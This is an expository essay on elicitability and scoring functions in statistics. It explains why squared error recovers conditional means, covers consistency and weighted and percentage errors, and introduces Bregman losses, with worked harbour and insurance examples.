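# Elicitability and Conditional Expectations: Why a Squared-Error Loss Recovers a Conditional Functional

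## Point forecasts and conditional expectations

A point forecast is a single number given for an uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the final cost of an insurance claim. The forecaster has to summarize the possible outcomes and their probabilities in one figure, perhaps the average or the median. Such a summary is elicitable if some penalty for wrong forecasts is lowest, on average, exactly when the forecaster reports that summary. Elicitability helps statisticians compare forecasters fairly. It also helps them identify what a program has learned once it has minimized its average error. If the error measure is squared error, the most common choice, the program has learned a conditional expectation, which is the average outcome given the information available to the program.

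### One distribution, many forecasts

The damage that weather does to a harbour in a day is an example small enough to work by hand. X is the weather and Y is the damage in thousands of euros. The weather is calm with probability 3/4 and stormy with probability 1/4. The damage is 10 with probability 0.2 on a calm day and 0.6 on a stormy day, and otherwise it is 0.

Someone who has not looked out of the window has a single probability distribution for Y, which lists the possible values and their probabilities. The chance of damage is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, so Y is 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3.

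A *functional* is a rule that assigns a number to a probability distribution. The mean is a functional, and here it equals 3. The median is another, and it equals 0 because damage is 0 more often than not. The 0.9-quantile, the lowest level that damage stays at or below with probability at least 0.9, is 10. (Some functionals give a set or a vector of numbers. If 0 and 10 were equally likely, every number from 0 to 10 would be a median.) A forecaster asked only to "predict the damage" could therefore reasonably answer 3, 0 or 10, depending on which functional they chose.

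A *scoring function*, or loss, is a charge S(x, y) for having forecast x when the outcome turns out to be y. Lower is better. Squared error charges (x − y)² and absolute error charges |x − y|. Before the outcome is in, the forecaster can only work with the *expected loss*, the average charge weighted by the probabilities. For squared error in the harbour it is

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(x,Y) = 0.7\,(x-0)^2 + 0.3\,(x-10)^2 .$$

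Under squared error, a forecast of 3 has an expected loss of 21, compared with 30 for a forecast of 0. For the same distribution, absolute error reverses the order, with an expected loss of 4.2 for the forecast of 3 and 3 for the forecast of 0.

People who evaluate forecasts surprisingly often overlook that the scoring function determines which functional a forecaster should report. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (a 2009 preprint, published in a journal in 2011), Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters. A statistician who knows how the simulation works forecasts the true mean for each day, an optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist beats the statistician on absolute error,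 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist does best on relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the forecast. The statistician loses on absolute error because it rewards forecasting the median, which in this simulation is less than half the mean. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast must either announce the scoring function in advance or name the functional they want.

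A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty based on the outcome and the forecaster's whole probability distribution, for instance "0 with probability 0.7, 10 with probability 0.3". For a yes-or-no event, the distribution is given by one probability p. The oldest scoring rule, the Brier score, then assigns the penalty (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting their true distribution is the only way for a forecaster to minimise the expected penalty.

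The difference matters because a scoring function doesn't test most of the distribution. Suppose a forecaster submits a full distribution and the judge applies squared error to its mean. This is enough to elicit the mean, but the honest forecaster in the harbour then has the same expected loss as one who says the damage will be exactly 3, which is impossible.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, would prefer the name "loss function" for any scoring rule in which a lower score is better, but they accept that the established term is here to stay. Names also vary for point forecasts. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) uses *loss*, while *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) usually uses *scoring function* for the same mathematical object.

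### What the forecaster knows

Now let the forecaster look at the weather first. Multiplying out the probabilities gives four possible days.

| | Y = 0 | Y = 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Stormy | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The *conditional distribution* of Y given a stormy day comes from a two-step recipe in the MIT lecture slides of Sheffield, in *Conditional expectation*: keep only the cases with the given value, then divide by the total probability of that value. The stormy row becomes 0.4 and 0.6. A *conditional functional* is a functional applied to such a row. The conditional mean, or *conditional expectation*, is 6 on a stormy day and 2 on a calm one. Tindel, in *Conditional expectation*, gives a formula that does it in one go,

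$$m(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,Y\,\mathbf{1}(X=x)\,]}{P(X=x)},$$

where the indicator **1**(X = x) is 1 if X equals x and 0 otherwise. For a stormy day this is 10 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 6.

The function m takes two values, depending on the weather. Because the weather X is random, m(X) is a random variable, equal to 2 with probability 3/4 and 6 with probability 1/4. It is the forecast of someone who has not yet looked out of the window but knows what they will say in either case. This usually confuses people because they expect an expectation to be a number. The mean of m(X) is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3, which is the overall mean of the damage.

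In *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for Swiss actuaries, Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022) model the final cost Y of 82,017 claims for workplace injuries and deaths, using features X such as the worker's age, pay and hours. They model the conditional expectation of the cost because it informs pricing, and because averaging the model's forecasts over all the claims estimates the expected cost of a claim in the whole portfolio. They also warn against expecting the features to determine the cost. Two workers with the same recorded features can have very different claims, and the conditional distribution of Y given X describes this remaining variation.

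Dividing by a row total fails when X is a continuous measurement like air pressure, because any exact reading has probability zero. Probability theorists avoid this problem by describing what the forecaster can find out, without reference to any single reading. An event, such as "the day was stormy", is a yes-or-no question about the outcome. The forecaster's *information set* is the collection of questions the forecaster can answer with the available information. This collection must be a *sigma-algebra*, which means that it contains the sure event, the negation of every question in it, and, for any sequence of questions in it, the question of whether at least one has the answer yes.

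A forecaster who sees only the weather can answer four such questions. Two depend on the weather (was it calm, was it stormy), and two always have the same answer (did something happen, did nothing happen). "Was there damage?" is not one of the four. According to course notes from Carnegie Mellon University (2006), a sigma-algebra containing only the two questions with fixed answers carries no information. The notes also use the example of a die, where knowing the roll is equivalent to knowing the answers to "was it a 1?", "was it a 2?" and so on up to 6.

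With that in hand the general definition is short. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the information set and let Y have a finite mean. The conditional expectation of Y given $\mathcal{G}$ is a random variable m whose value depends only on the answers to questions in $\mathcal{G}$ (in the jargon, m is $\mathcal{G}$-measurable), and which satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\,m\,\mathbf{1}_A\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,Y\,\mathbf{1}_A\,] \quad \text{for every event } A \text{ in } \mathcal{G}.$$

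In words, m and Y have the same average over every set of days that the forecaster can recognise. In the harbour example, if A is the set of stormy days, the left side is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 and the right side is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. Such an m always exists, and any two such m are equal with probability one.

A conditional expectation is relative to an information set, so an outcome has no single "true" conditional mean independent of what somebody knows. Zitkovic (2013), in *Conditional Expectation*, takes six equally likely outcomes with the values 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 7. If we know which consecutive pair the outcome belongs to, the conditional expectation is 2, 4 or 6. If we know only whether the outcome is among the first four or the last two, it is 3 or 6. The coarser forecast of 3 is the average of the finer forecasts 2 and 4.

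Thinking of a sigma-algebra as a collection of questions can be misleading. Tindel draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and considers the sigma-algebra of all sets that are countable or have a countable complement. The answer to each question in this collection is known with probability one before the draw, even though the collection includes "was it exactly x?" for every x and so seems to give complete information. The conditional expectation of any quantity that depends on the draw is therefore its ordinary mean, as if one knew nothing.

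The same construction works for other functionals. In *Measurability of functionals and of ideal point forecasts*, Fissler and Holzmann (2022) define the *ideal point forecast* as the target functional applied to the conditional distribution given the information set. They show that for moments, quantiles and essentially every functional in practical use, the result depends only on that information, which much of the earlier literature had assumed without proof. Otherwise it would require knowledge the forecaster lacks and would not be a forecast.

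### Numbers that never occur

Suppose a program receives a thousand daily records from the harbour, each giving the weather and the damage. In typical proportions, 750 days are calm and 250 are stormy, with damage 10 on 150 days of each kind. The program must choose one forecast a for calm days and one forecast b for stormy days to minimise the total squared error.

On the calm days, the total squared error is 600a² + 150(10 − a)², which is 15,000 at a = 0, 12,000 at a = 2 and 12,750 at a = 3. On the stormy days, the total is 6,250 at b = 5, 6,000 at b = 6 and 10,000 at b = 10. The program settles on a = 2 and b = 6 because these values minimize the two totals.

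Neither number appears in the records, where every damage figure is 0 or 10. More observations would not produce a stormy day labelled 6, because 6 is the mean of the damage distribution for stormy days and each day gives a single draw from that distribution. The loss compares the forecast only with that draw. Even so, forecasting 0 or 10 gives a higher expected loss than forecasting the conditional mean, as a comparison of three forecasting rules shows.

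| Forecasting rule | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 if calm, 6 if stormy | 18 | 3.6 |
| 3 always | 21 | 4.2 |
| 0 if calm, 10 if stormy | 25 | 2.5 |

The third rule always forecasts the more likely outcome. Under squared error it ranks below a forecaster who ignores the weather, although it ranks first under absolute error.

One could shrug this off. With two kinds of weather the program has merely averaged the damage in each group, and anyone could have done so with a pencil. That reply works only while there are groups. Replace the two weather types by pressure, wind speed and temperature to several decimal places, and hardly any two days share the same X. There is nothing left to average, just one 0 or 10 beside each reading. The function m still has the lowest expected squared error of all functions of X. (The word "expected" matters. On a finite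 set of records a flexible enough program can reach zero error by memorising them, which is why Fissler and colleagues insist on judging a model by data it was not trained on.)

Weather models that learn from past data by minimising squared error produce maps that are too smooth, and *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) traces the smoothness to the loss. A storm forecast in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the storm was and once where it wasn't, so hedging reduces the expected error. Suppose the true quantity has standard deviation 1 and the forecast has the right mean, standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is then s² − 2ρs + 1, which is lowest at s = ρ. If the weather is only partly predictable, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error therefore varies less than the weather does. The same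 formula applies to the harbour example after rescaling. The forecasts 2 and 6 have a standard deviation of about 1.7 and the damage has one of about 4.6, and the ratio, 0.38, equals the correlation between them.

Whether this blurriness is a defect depends on what the user needs. *WeatherMesh-3* (2025), a report on an operational global forecasting model, notes that a blurry map with a lower error is often less useful than a sharper one with a slightly higher error. A conditional mean is of little use to someone who wants a plausible picture of tomorrow's weather, but it is the right number for someone pricing insurance against tomorrow's storm.

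The mean is only one functional of a distribution. Damage on a stormy day also has a median of 10, which minimising absolute error finds, and a variance of 24, which, like the mean of 6, never appears in the records. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that for every elicitable functional, a scoring function that recovers it for a single distribution also recovers it for conditional distributions. They also recall Gneiting's finding that the variance is not elicitable, so no scoring function recovers it the way squared error recovers the mean. Which features of a conditional distribution can a program find by minimising a loss on single outcomes, and why those?

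## When a scoring function is consistent and a functional is elicitable

Working out why the best-informed forecaster in Gneiting's simulation lost leads straight to the definitions on which the theory rests. The asset price on day t is Y_t = Z_t², where Z_t is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that changes from day to day:

$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.20\,Z_{t-1}^2 + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.05 .$$

A volatile day makes another volatile day more likely, and the variance averages 1 over the long run. The statistician forecasts σ_t², the conditional mean of the price, while the optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The table gives their average scores, including the absolute percentage error |(x − y)/y|. A fourth competitor, whom Gneiting calls Mr. Bayes, has the same information as the statistician but also learns the scoring function before forecasting.

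| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The price is so skewed that it falls below its conditional mean on about 68% of days, and on those days the statistician's forecast is too high. Forecasting the mean is still best under squared error, because the rare enormous prices dominate the average, but it isn't best under absolute error. With the variance held at 1, the expected absolute error is 0.968 for the statistician's forecast of 1 (the mean), 0.962 for the pessimist's forecast of 0.05, and 0.857 for a forecast of 0.455 (the median). The statistician is too far above the median and the pessimist too far below it, and the pessimist's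 error happens to be slightly smaller.

Relative error has the forecast in the denominator, so it penalizes high forecasts less. For a constant forecast, the average relative error is the average absolute error divided by the forecast, so the optimist's 4.35 becomes 4.35 / 5 = 0.87, and the pessimist's 0.96 becomes about 19.

Absolute percentage error divides by the outcome, and prices close to zero are common enough here that the expected error is infinite for every positive forecast. The averages in the table therefore depend heavily on a few days when the price was nearly zero. When Ziegel (2025) reran the simulation in *Point predictions and elicitability*, all four rankings of the original three forecasters stayed the same, but the statistician's absolute percentage error was 19,796. Mr. Bayes deals with this by forecasting 0.0000000001 every day, which is wrong by almost exactly 100%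 of the price each time and so gives a score of 1.00.

Mr. Bayes and the statistician have the same information, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.97 comes entirely from which functional of the distribution each reports.

### The definitions

Fix a class $\mathcal{F}$ of probability distributions, the ones the outcome might have. Let T be a functional on this class, with T(F) the set of its values at F (usually a single number), and write $\mathbb{E}_F$ for the average when Y has distribution F. A scoring function S is *consistent* for T relative to $\mathcal{F}$ if no forecast x ever has a lower expected score than a value t in T(F):

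$$\mathbb{E}_F\,S(x,Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_F\,S(t,Y) \quad \text{for all forecasts } x,\ \text{all } F \in \mathcal{F} \text{ and all } t \in T(F).$$

A consistent scoring function is *strictly consistent* if equality holds only when x is in T(F). The functional T is *elicitable* relative to $\mathcal{F}$ if at least one scoring function is strictly consistent for T relative to $\mathcal{F}$.

Consistency alone is a weak requirement. Brehmer (2017) points out in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* that a constant scoring function is consistent for every functional. A forecaster who is charged 7 euros whatever happens has no incentive to report the mean rather than any other value. Only strict consistency provides that incentive. The definition allows for sets because functionals like the median can have more than one value. When damage of 0 and damage of 10 are equally likely,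 every value from 0 to 10 has an expected absolute error of 5, but this tie doesn't violate strict consistency because all of those values are medians.

The words "relative to $\mathcal{F}$" are easy to skip, and they matter even for the mean. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean relative to the distributions with finite variance. Relative to all distributions with a finite mean it is merely consistent. Some of those have infinite variance, and then the expected squared error is infinite whatever the forecast, so the true mean ties with every other number. (The mean is still elicitable on the larger class, through a different loss from the Bregman family.)

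Shrinking the class never hurts. A scoring function that is strictly consistent relative to $\mathcal{F}$ remains so relative to any part of $\mathcal{F}$, since there are only fewer inequalities to check. And it can help. Take the distributions with mean zero and a finite fourth moment. Their variance is just E[Y²], and

$$\mathbb{E}\,(x - Y^2)^2 = (x - \mathbb{E}[Y^2])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y^2).$$

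The last term doesn't involve x, so the score (x − y²)² is strictly consistent for the variance relative to this class. Brehmer also uses centred distributions to make this point, but he needs only finite second moments because he works with a more general family of losses. Likewise, the statistician's forecast σ_t² in the simulation is the variance of Z_t, and squared error against Z_t² elicits it because Z_t has mean zero.

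For the damage in the harbour, which has mean 3, the best forecast under that score is E[Y²] = 30, while the variance is 21. No other score would elicit the variance here, because none can do so on a class that contains two distributions with equal variances and different means, along with some mixture of the two. "The variance is not elicitable" is therefore shorthand for a statement about reasonably rich classes, and Brehmer admits that what counts as rich enough is subjective.

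A narrow class of distributions can also make the choice of score matter less. Gneiting cites Granger's 1969 work on distributions with a continuous, symmetric density and a single peak. Their mean, median and mode coincide, and any loss that depends only on the size of the error, and grows with it, is consistent for that common value. This may be part of why so many people can leave the functional unspecified without running into problems. For a skewed quantity like an asset price or an insurance claim, the mean, median and mode can differ, so the choice of functional matters.

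### Two ways to read one inequality

For a fixed F, consistency means that every t in T(F) minimises the expected score under F, so t is an optimal point forecast for somebody who believes F. S is therefore consistent for T exactly when, for every F in the class, every value in T(F) is an optimal point forecast under S. This is Theorem 1 in Gneiting's published article, and it follows directly from the definition.

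Gneiting states this equivalence as a numbered theorem, although it looks trivial, because researchers had been treating its two sides as separate problems. Decision theorists start from a loss and look for the best action, while people who evaluate forecasts start from a quantity of interest and look for a fair score. Proving that the median minimises expected absolute error also proves that absolute error is a fair score for forecasts of the median.

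A sensible loss can lead to an unexpected functional. For predictions of how long a patient will live, Henderson, Jones and Stare suggested in 2001 that a forecast of x months should count as right if death comes between x/2 and 2x months, and as wrong otherwise. This seems to capture what people mean by "reasonably accurate". The best forecast under this loss comes from the interval that holds the most probability among all intervals whose upper end is four times the lower end. It is twice the lower end of that interval, rather than the mean or median lifetime.

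Brehmer notes that any scoring function with a unique best forecast for each distribution defines an elicitable functional. Elicitable functionals are therefore plentiful, but it is much less clear whether the functional someone cares about is one of them.

The same inequality connects scores for single numbers with scoring rules for whole distributions. Suppose S is consistent for T, choose a value t_F in T(F) for each F, and charge a forecaster who submits the distribution F the amount R(F, y) = S(t_F, y). If the forecaster believes F but considers submitting G, then

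$$\mathbb{E}_F\,R(F,Y) = \mathbb{E}_F\,S(t_F,Y) \le \mathbb{E}_F\,S(t_G,Y) = \mathbb{E}_F\,R(G,Y),$$

where the inequality is just consistency with x = t_G. Honesty is optimal, so R is a proper scoring rule (Theorem 3).

The resulting scoring rule is usually not strictly proper. Any G with t_G = t_F has the same expected score as F, so when t_F = 3, somebody who claims that the damage will be exactly 3 could tie with the honest forecaster. A yes-or-no event is an exception because its mean is the probability of a yes, which fixes the whole distribution. With squared error, the construction then gives the Brier score, which is strictly proper.

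Gneiting wanted separate names for the two objects because earlier papers, including one of his own, had used the term "proper scoring rules" for scores that are consistent for a quantile.

### Rescaled forecasts

People often want a functional on another scale, such as the volatility σ_t instead of the variance σ_t². Let g be a one-to-one function, and suppose S is strictly consistent for T. Then

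$$S_g(x,y) = S(g^{-1}(x),\,y)$$

is strictly consistent for g(T). To see this, write the forecast as x = g(u). Its expected score is $\mathbb{E}_F\,S(u,Y)$, which is lowest exactly when u is in T(F), and that happens exactly when x is in g(T(F)). This is the revelation principle, Theorem 4, and it comes from Osband's doctoral thesis of 1985. In practice it means that the judge converts the forecast back to the old scale and scores it there.

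For the volatility, the recipe gives (x² − y)², whose expected value is lowest at x = σ_t. The transformation has to apply to the forecast, not the outcome. Scoring with (x − √y)² instead elicits the mean of √Y_t, which is only about 0.80σ_t, because the mean of a square root is generally not the square root of the mean.

The function g must also be one-to-one. Squaring is one-to-one for volatilities, which can't be negative, but not for means that can have either sign, because 2 and −2 have the same square. The square of such a mean is not elicitable when the class of distributions is rich.

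### Weighted scores and percentage errors

Percentage errors are squared or absolute errors with a weight attached. The squared percentage error, for instance, is

$$\left(\frac{x-y}{y}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{y^2}\,(x-y)^2,$$

so a miss counts for more when the outcome is small. A user might expect such a weight to change how much each day matters while leaving the target alone. It changes the target.

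Suppose Y has density f, and let w(y) ≥ 0 be a weight that depends only on the outcome and has a finite, positive mean. Let F^(w) be the distribution whose density is proportional to w(y)f(y). In F^(w), outcomes with a large weight are more likely than they really are. For any scoring function S,

$$\mathbb{E}_F\,[\,w(Y)\,S(x,Y)\,] = \mathbb{E}_F[w(Y)] \cdot \mathbb{E}_{F^{(w)}}\,S(x,Y).$$

The first factor on the right is positive and doesn't involve x, so the same forecasts minimise both expectations. If S is strictly consistent for T, the weighted score w(y)S(x, y) is therefore strictly consistent for T applied to F^(w), for those F whose reweighted version also belongs to the class. That is Theorem 5. (The proof printed in Gneiting's appendix has the factor upside down, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

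With squared error as S, the best forecast is the mean of the reweighted distribution, E[Y w(Y)] / E[w(Y)]. Setting w(y) = 1/y² gives the answer for squared percentage error:

$$x = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1/Y]}{\mathbb{E}[1/Y^2]} .$$

Consider an insurance claim Y that costs 1 or 10 thousand euros with equal probability. Its mean is 5.5. The mean of 1/Y is 0.55 and the mean of 1/Y² is 0.505, so the forecast that minimises the expected squared percentage error is 0.55 / 0.505, or about 1.09. Weighting each outcome by 1/Y² changes the probabilities to 100/101 for a cost of 1 and 1/101 for a cost of 10, so the expensive claims barely affect the forecast. The expected squared percentage error is 0.40 at 1.09, against 10.2 at the true mean. A program that minimises this loss over thousands of such claims will settle near 1.09, and an insurer who reads the result as an average cost will underestimate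 that cost by a factor of about five and could go bankrupt.

Any bias is downward, because the weight 1/y² falls as y rises. The reweighted mean is lower than the ordinary mean whenever the outcome varies, and equal to it otherwise.

Absolute percentage error is absolute error with weight 1/y, so its best forecast is the median of the distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y, which also tends to be far too low. Gneiting collects three surveys of businesses, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44 to 52 percent of respondents used absolute percentage error and 10 percent or less used squared error. Percentages are easy to explain to a manager, but a company that judges its demand forecasters this way gives them an incentive to forecast low, and it may not know that.

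Relative error needs one more step, because the forecast is in the denominator. Rewriting it as

$$\left|\frac{x-y}{x}\right| = y\,\left|\frac{1}{x} - \frac{1}{y}\right|$$

gives a weight of y on the absolute error of the reciprocals. For positive quantities the median of 1/Y is the reciprocal of the median of Y, so the unweighted part is consistent for the median. The best forecast under relative error is then the median of the distribution with density proportional to y f(y). In the simulation this is 2.366σ_t², more than twice the conditional mean, and forecasting it is how Mr. Bayes got 0.75.

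Patton had used simulation and numerical methods to estimate such optimal forecasts for a family of volatile prices. The theorem gives their exact values. In the Gaussian case, Patton's estimate and the exact value barely differ (2.360 against 2.366), but when Z_t has a heavy-tailed t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, Patton's estimate is 3.10 and the exact value is 3.40.

The theorem doesn't cover weights that depend on the forecast, so each of those needs its own calculation. With u = 1/x, the expected value of the squared relative error (x − y)²/x² is 1 − 2u E[Y] + u² E[Y²]. This is lowest at u = E[Y]/E[Y²], so the best forecast is E[Y²]/E[Y], which is 9.18 for the claim that costs 1 or 10. The best forecast for the same claim is 5.5 if we use the plain squared error, and 1.09 if we divide the squared error by the square of the outcome instead of the square of the forecast.

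### Where the ideas came from

Savage's 1971 article on eliciting personal probabilities and expectations is the usual starting point. According to Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, it appeared the month after Savage's sudden death and grew out of at least ten years of discussions with the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. Savage worked out which scores make the mean the best report. Osband's thesis, on incentives for better cost forecasts, contained the general notion of an elicitable functional, but Osband never published it. In the same year as the thesis, the meteorologists Murphy and Daan introduced the word "consistent" for scores that match the directive a forecaster has received. They stressed that a score can only be consistent *for* something, not in general. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham coined the word "elicitable" in 2008 at a conference on electronic commerce,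 and *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) still credits them with the definition.

Osband assumed that outcomes lie in a bounded range, and Lambert and colleagues assumed that there are finitely many outcomes. Gneiting's article combined earlier results in one framework without those restrictions and added five theorems.

| Theorem | Subject | Status in 2011 |
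|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consistent scores and optimal forecasts | Known |
| 2 | Mixtures of consistent scores | New |
| 3 | Proper scoring rules from consistent scores | Known |
| 4 | Revelation principle | Osband |
| 5 | Weighted scores | New, with known special cases |
| 6 | A necessary condition for elicitability | Osband; Lambert and colleagues |
| 7 | Scores for the mean | Savage |
| 8 | Scores for ratios of expectations | New |
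| 9 | Scores for quantiles | Thomson 1979, Saerens 2000 |
| 10 | Scores for expectiles, asymmetric relatives of the mean | New |
| 11 | The mean of the worst outcomes is not elicitable | New |

One known special case of Theorem 5 is squared percentage error, which Park and Stefanski solved in 1998. Theorem numbers in citations depend on the version cited. Gneiting's preprint numbers theorems by section, so the duality is Theorem 2.2 there and the weighted scores are Theorem 2.7.

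Theorem 2, the least conspicuous of the new results, states that if several scoring functions are consistent for the same functional, so is any sum or weighted average of them with nonnegative weights. This follows from adding up the inequalities that define consistency. Conversely, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, later represented the consistent scores for quantiles and expectiles as mixtures of simpler ones.

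The scoring functions being added must be consistent for the same functional. In the harbour example, if we add absolute error to squared error, the expected score is lowest at 2.8, which is neither the mean (3) nor the median (0).

### Naming the score or the functional in advance

The duality implies that a judge should announce either the score or the functional beforehand. Forecasters who know the score can work out the best response, as Mr. Bayes did, and a judge who names a functional must then use a score that is consistent for it. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed in 2009 that surveys just ask forecasters to "predict" the outcome. Some respondents may then report means and others medians or other quantiles, while users of the survey sometimes assume that all the answers are means. Ziegel told a summer school in 2025 that a request for the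 "best point prediction" is usually not a well-defined task.

Whether to announce a scoring function or a functional depends on what the user knows. Some scores are meaningful in themselves, such as one that reflects actual economic costs, an example given by Fissler (2018) in *The Elicitation Problem*. If a shop loses four euros for each item it runs short and one euro for each item left over, that loss is the score, and the order that minimizes expected loss is the 0.8-quantile of demand. When no such costs are available, it is more natural to name the functional. Many scores may be strictly consistent for that functional, and they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently on a finite set of records.

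A common recommendation is to report several error measures side by side. Gneiting accepts this provided all the measures are consistent for the same functional. If a forecasting competition uses scores with different targets, its organisers should let participants submit a separate number for each target.

Some common measures divide a forecaster's average score by that of a simple reference method, such as repeating yesterday's value. This leaves the ranking unchanged, so the theory still applies, at least approximately, when there are many forecasts. Other measures take the median of the individual scores or trim off the worst ones. These summaries aren't averages, and Gneiting knew of hardly any theory about which forecasts they favour.

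The U.S. Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including the root mean squared error and the mean absolute percentage error. The best estimate is a mean under the squared error and the median of a reweighted distribution under the percentage error. Gneiting called it impossible to design estimates that minimise both, and suggested that the Bureau's administrative or political leadership name a target functional.

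## Why squared error recovers the mean, and which other losses do

If the Census Bureau's leadership had named the mean as its target, the Bureau's statisticians would still have needed a score consistent for the mean. Squared error is the obvious candidate, and a few lines of algebra show why it works. Finding every other loss that works takes more effort.

### Splitting the error at the mean

Let Y have mean μ and finite variance, and let x be any forecast. Write the error as x − Y = (x − μ) + (μ − Y) and square it:

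$$(x-Y)^2 = (x-\mu)^2 + 2(x-\mu)(\mu-Y) + (\mu-Y)^2 .$$

Now average over Y. In the middle term x − μ is a constant and μ − Y averages to zero, so the term vanishes, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}(x-Y)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (x-\mu)^2 .$$

The variance doesn't depend on the forecast x. The other term in the expected squared error, (x − μ)², is zero at x = μ and positive everywhere else, so the mean is the only best forecast.

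On a calm day in the harbour, damage is 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. The mean is 2 and the variance is 0.2 × 10² − 2² = 16, so a forecast of x has an expected squared error of 16 + (x − 2)². A forecast of 0 scores 20 on average, a forecast of 3 scores 17, and a forecast of 10 scores 80. The best forecast is the mean, 2, which still scores 16 because no single number is close to both 0 and 10.

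Calculus gives the same answer. The derivative of the expected squared error with respect to the forecast x is 2(x − μ), which is negative below the mean μ and positive above it, so the expected error is smallest at the mean. On the calm day the derivative is 2 × 0.8x − 2 × 0.2(10 − x). Each term is twice the probability of an outcome times its distance from the forecast, and the two terms cancel at x = 2.

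Under absolute error, the best forecast depends on the probabilities of outcomes above and below it, not on their distance from it. For x between 0 and 10, the expected absolute error on a calm day is 0.8x + 0.2(10 − x) = 2 + 0.6x. This increases with x, so the best forecast is 0, the median. If the damage on a bad day were 1,000 instead of 10, the best forecast under absolute error would still be 0, while the mean would rise from 2 to 200.

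### When the variance is infinite

When the variance is infinite, every forecast has infinite expected squared error, so squared error is no longer strictly consistent for the mean. Suppose an insurance claim costs more than y with probability $y^{-1.5}$ for every y ≥ 1. The mean cost is 3, but huge claims are frequent enough to make E[Y²] infinite.

The infinity comes from a term that doesn't involve the forecast. Expand (x − y)² as x² − 2xy + y² and drop the y². The expected value of what is left is

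$$x^2 - 2x\mu = (x-\mu)^2 - \mu^2 ,$$

which is finite whenever the mean is, and lowest only at x = μ. For the insurance claim it is (x − 3)² − 9.

Dropping a term like this usually has no effect. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, note that a strictly consistent score stays strictly consistent if we multiply it by a positive constant or add a function of the outcome alone. But the added function must have a finite expected value under every distribution in the class, and y² does not meet that condition here. The sum of y² over a thousand recorded claims is still finite, though, so the average of those claims minimizes both versions of the score.

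The shortened score has the drawback that it can be negative: a perfect forecast of y scores −y². Ziegel uses a different repair, which keeps every score at zero or above. It starts from the function φ(y) = y²/(1 + |y|), which resembles y² near zero but grows only like |y| far out. The recipe in the next subsection turns φ into a loss, and for nonnegative forecasts and outcomes that loss simplifies to

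$$S(x,y) = \frac{(x-y)^2}{(1+x)^2\,(1+y)} .$$

For large y this loss grows only in proportion to y, so its expected value is finite whenever the mean is. Weighting the squared error by 1/(1 + y) alone would pull the best forecast below the mean, but the factor 1/(1 + x)² penalizes low forecasts more heavily, by exactly enough to bring the best forecast back to the mean. The mean is therefore elicitable relative to all distributions with a finite mean.

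### Bregman losses

The recipe takes a convex function φ, one whose graph never bends downward, and sets

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x) .$$

Here φ(x) + φ′(x)(y − x) is the height at y of the tangent that touches the graph at x. A convex graph never goes below its tangents, so the loss, which is the gap between graph and tangent at y, is never negative. Losses of this form are *Bregman losses*. With φ(y) = y² the gap is y² − x² − 2x(y − x), which is (x − y)². (If the graph has a kink at x, the slope of any line that touches it there from below will do for φ′(x).)

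Every Bregman loss is consistent for the mean, as long as E[φ(Y)] is finite. The proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(x,Y) - \mathbb{E}\,S(\mu,Y) = \phi(\mu) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(\mu-x) \ge 0 .$$

The terms E[φ(Y)] cancel, and Y otherwise appears only to the first power, so averaging replaces it with μ. The right-hand side is S(x, μ), the gap at μ between the graph of φ and its tangent at x. If φ is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches, the gap is zero only when x = μ, so the loss is strictly consistent.

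Rearranging gives E S(x, Y) = S(x, μ) + E S(μ, Y), where S(x, μ) is the excess loss from forecasting x instead of the mean, and E S(μ, Y) is the minimum expected loss. For squared error, this is again the variance decomposition, and the minimum is the variance of Y. *Bregman variation of semimartingales* (2024) proves such a decomposition for any finite convex φ and any Y with a finite mean, and also covers forecasts that use an information set.

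These are some common choices of φ. The last column gives the second derivative of φ.

| φ(y) | Loss | Usual name | φ″(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y² | (x − y)² | Squared error | 2 |
| y log y | y log(y/x) − y + x | Poisson deviance (halved) | 1/x |
| −log y | y/x − log(y/x) − 1 | QLIKE | 1/x² |

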